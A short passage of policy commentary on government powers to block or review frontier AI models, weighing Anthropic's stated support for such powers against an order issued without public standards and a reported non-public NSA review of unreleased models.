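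Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for much of this days before the order. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei argued that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic therefore cannot object to the power itself, only to how officials used it. It has a good case that protections were missing, since the order came with no public standard or independent review. Its case is weaker if it expects to decide for itself when a risk is unacceptable.

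Since then, officials seem to have moved toward controlling models less publicly. According to the Axios report that Constantin summarizes, the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Axios compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The reviews may be careful and fair, but a company that suspected favoritism could not check, because it would not know how officials had treated its competitors.
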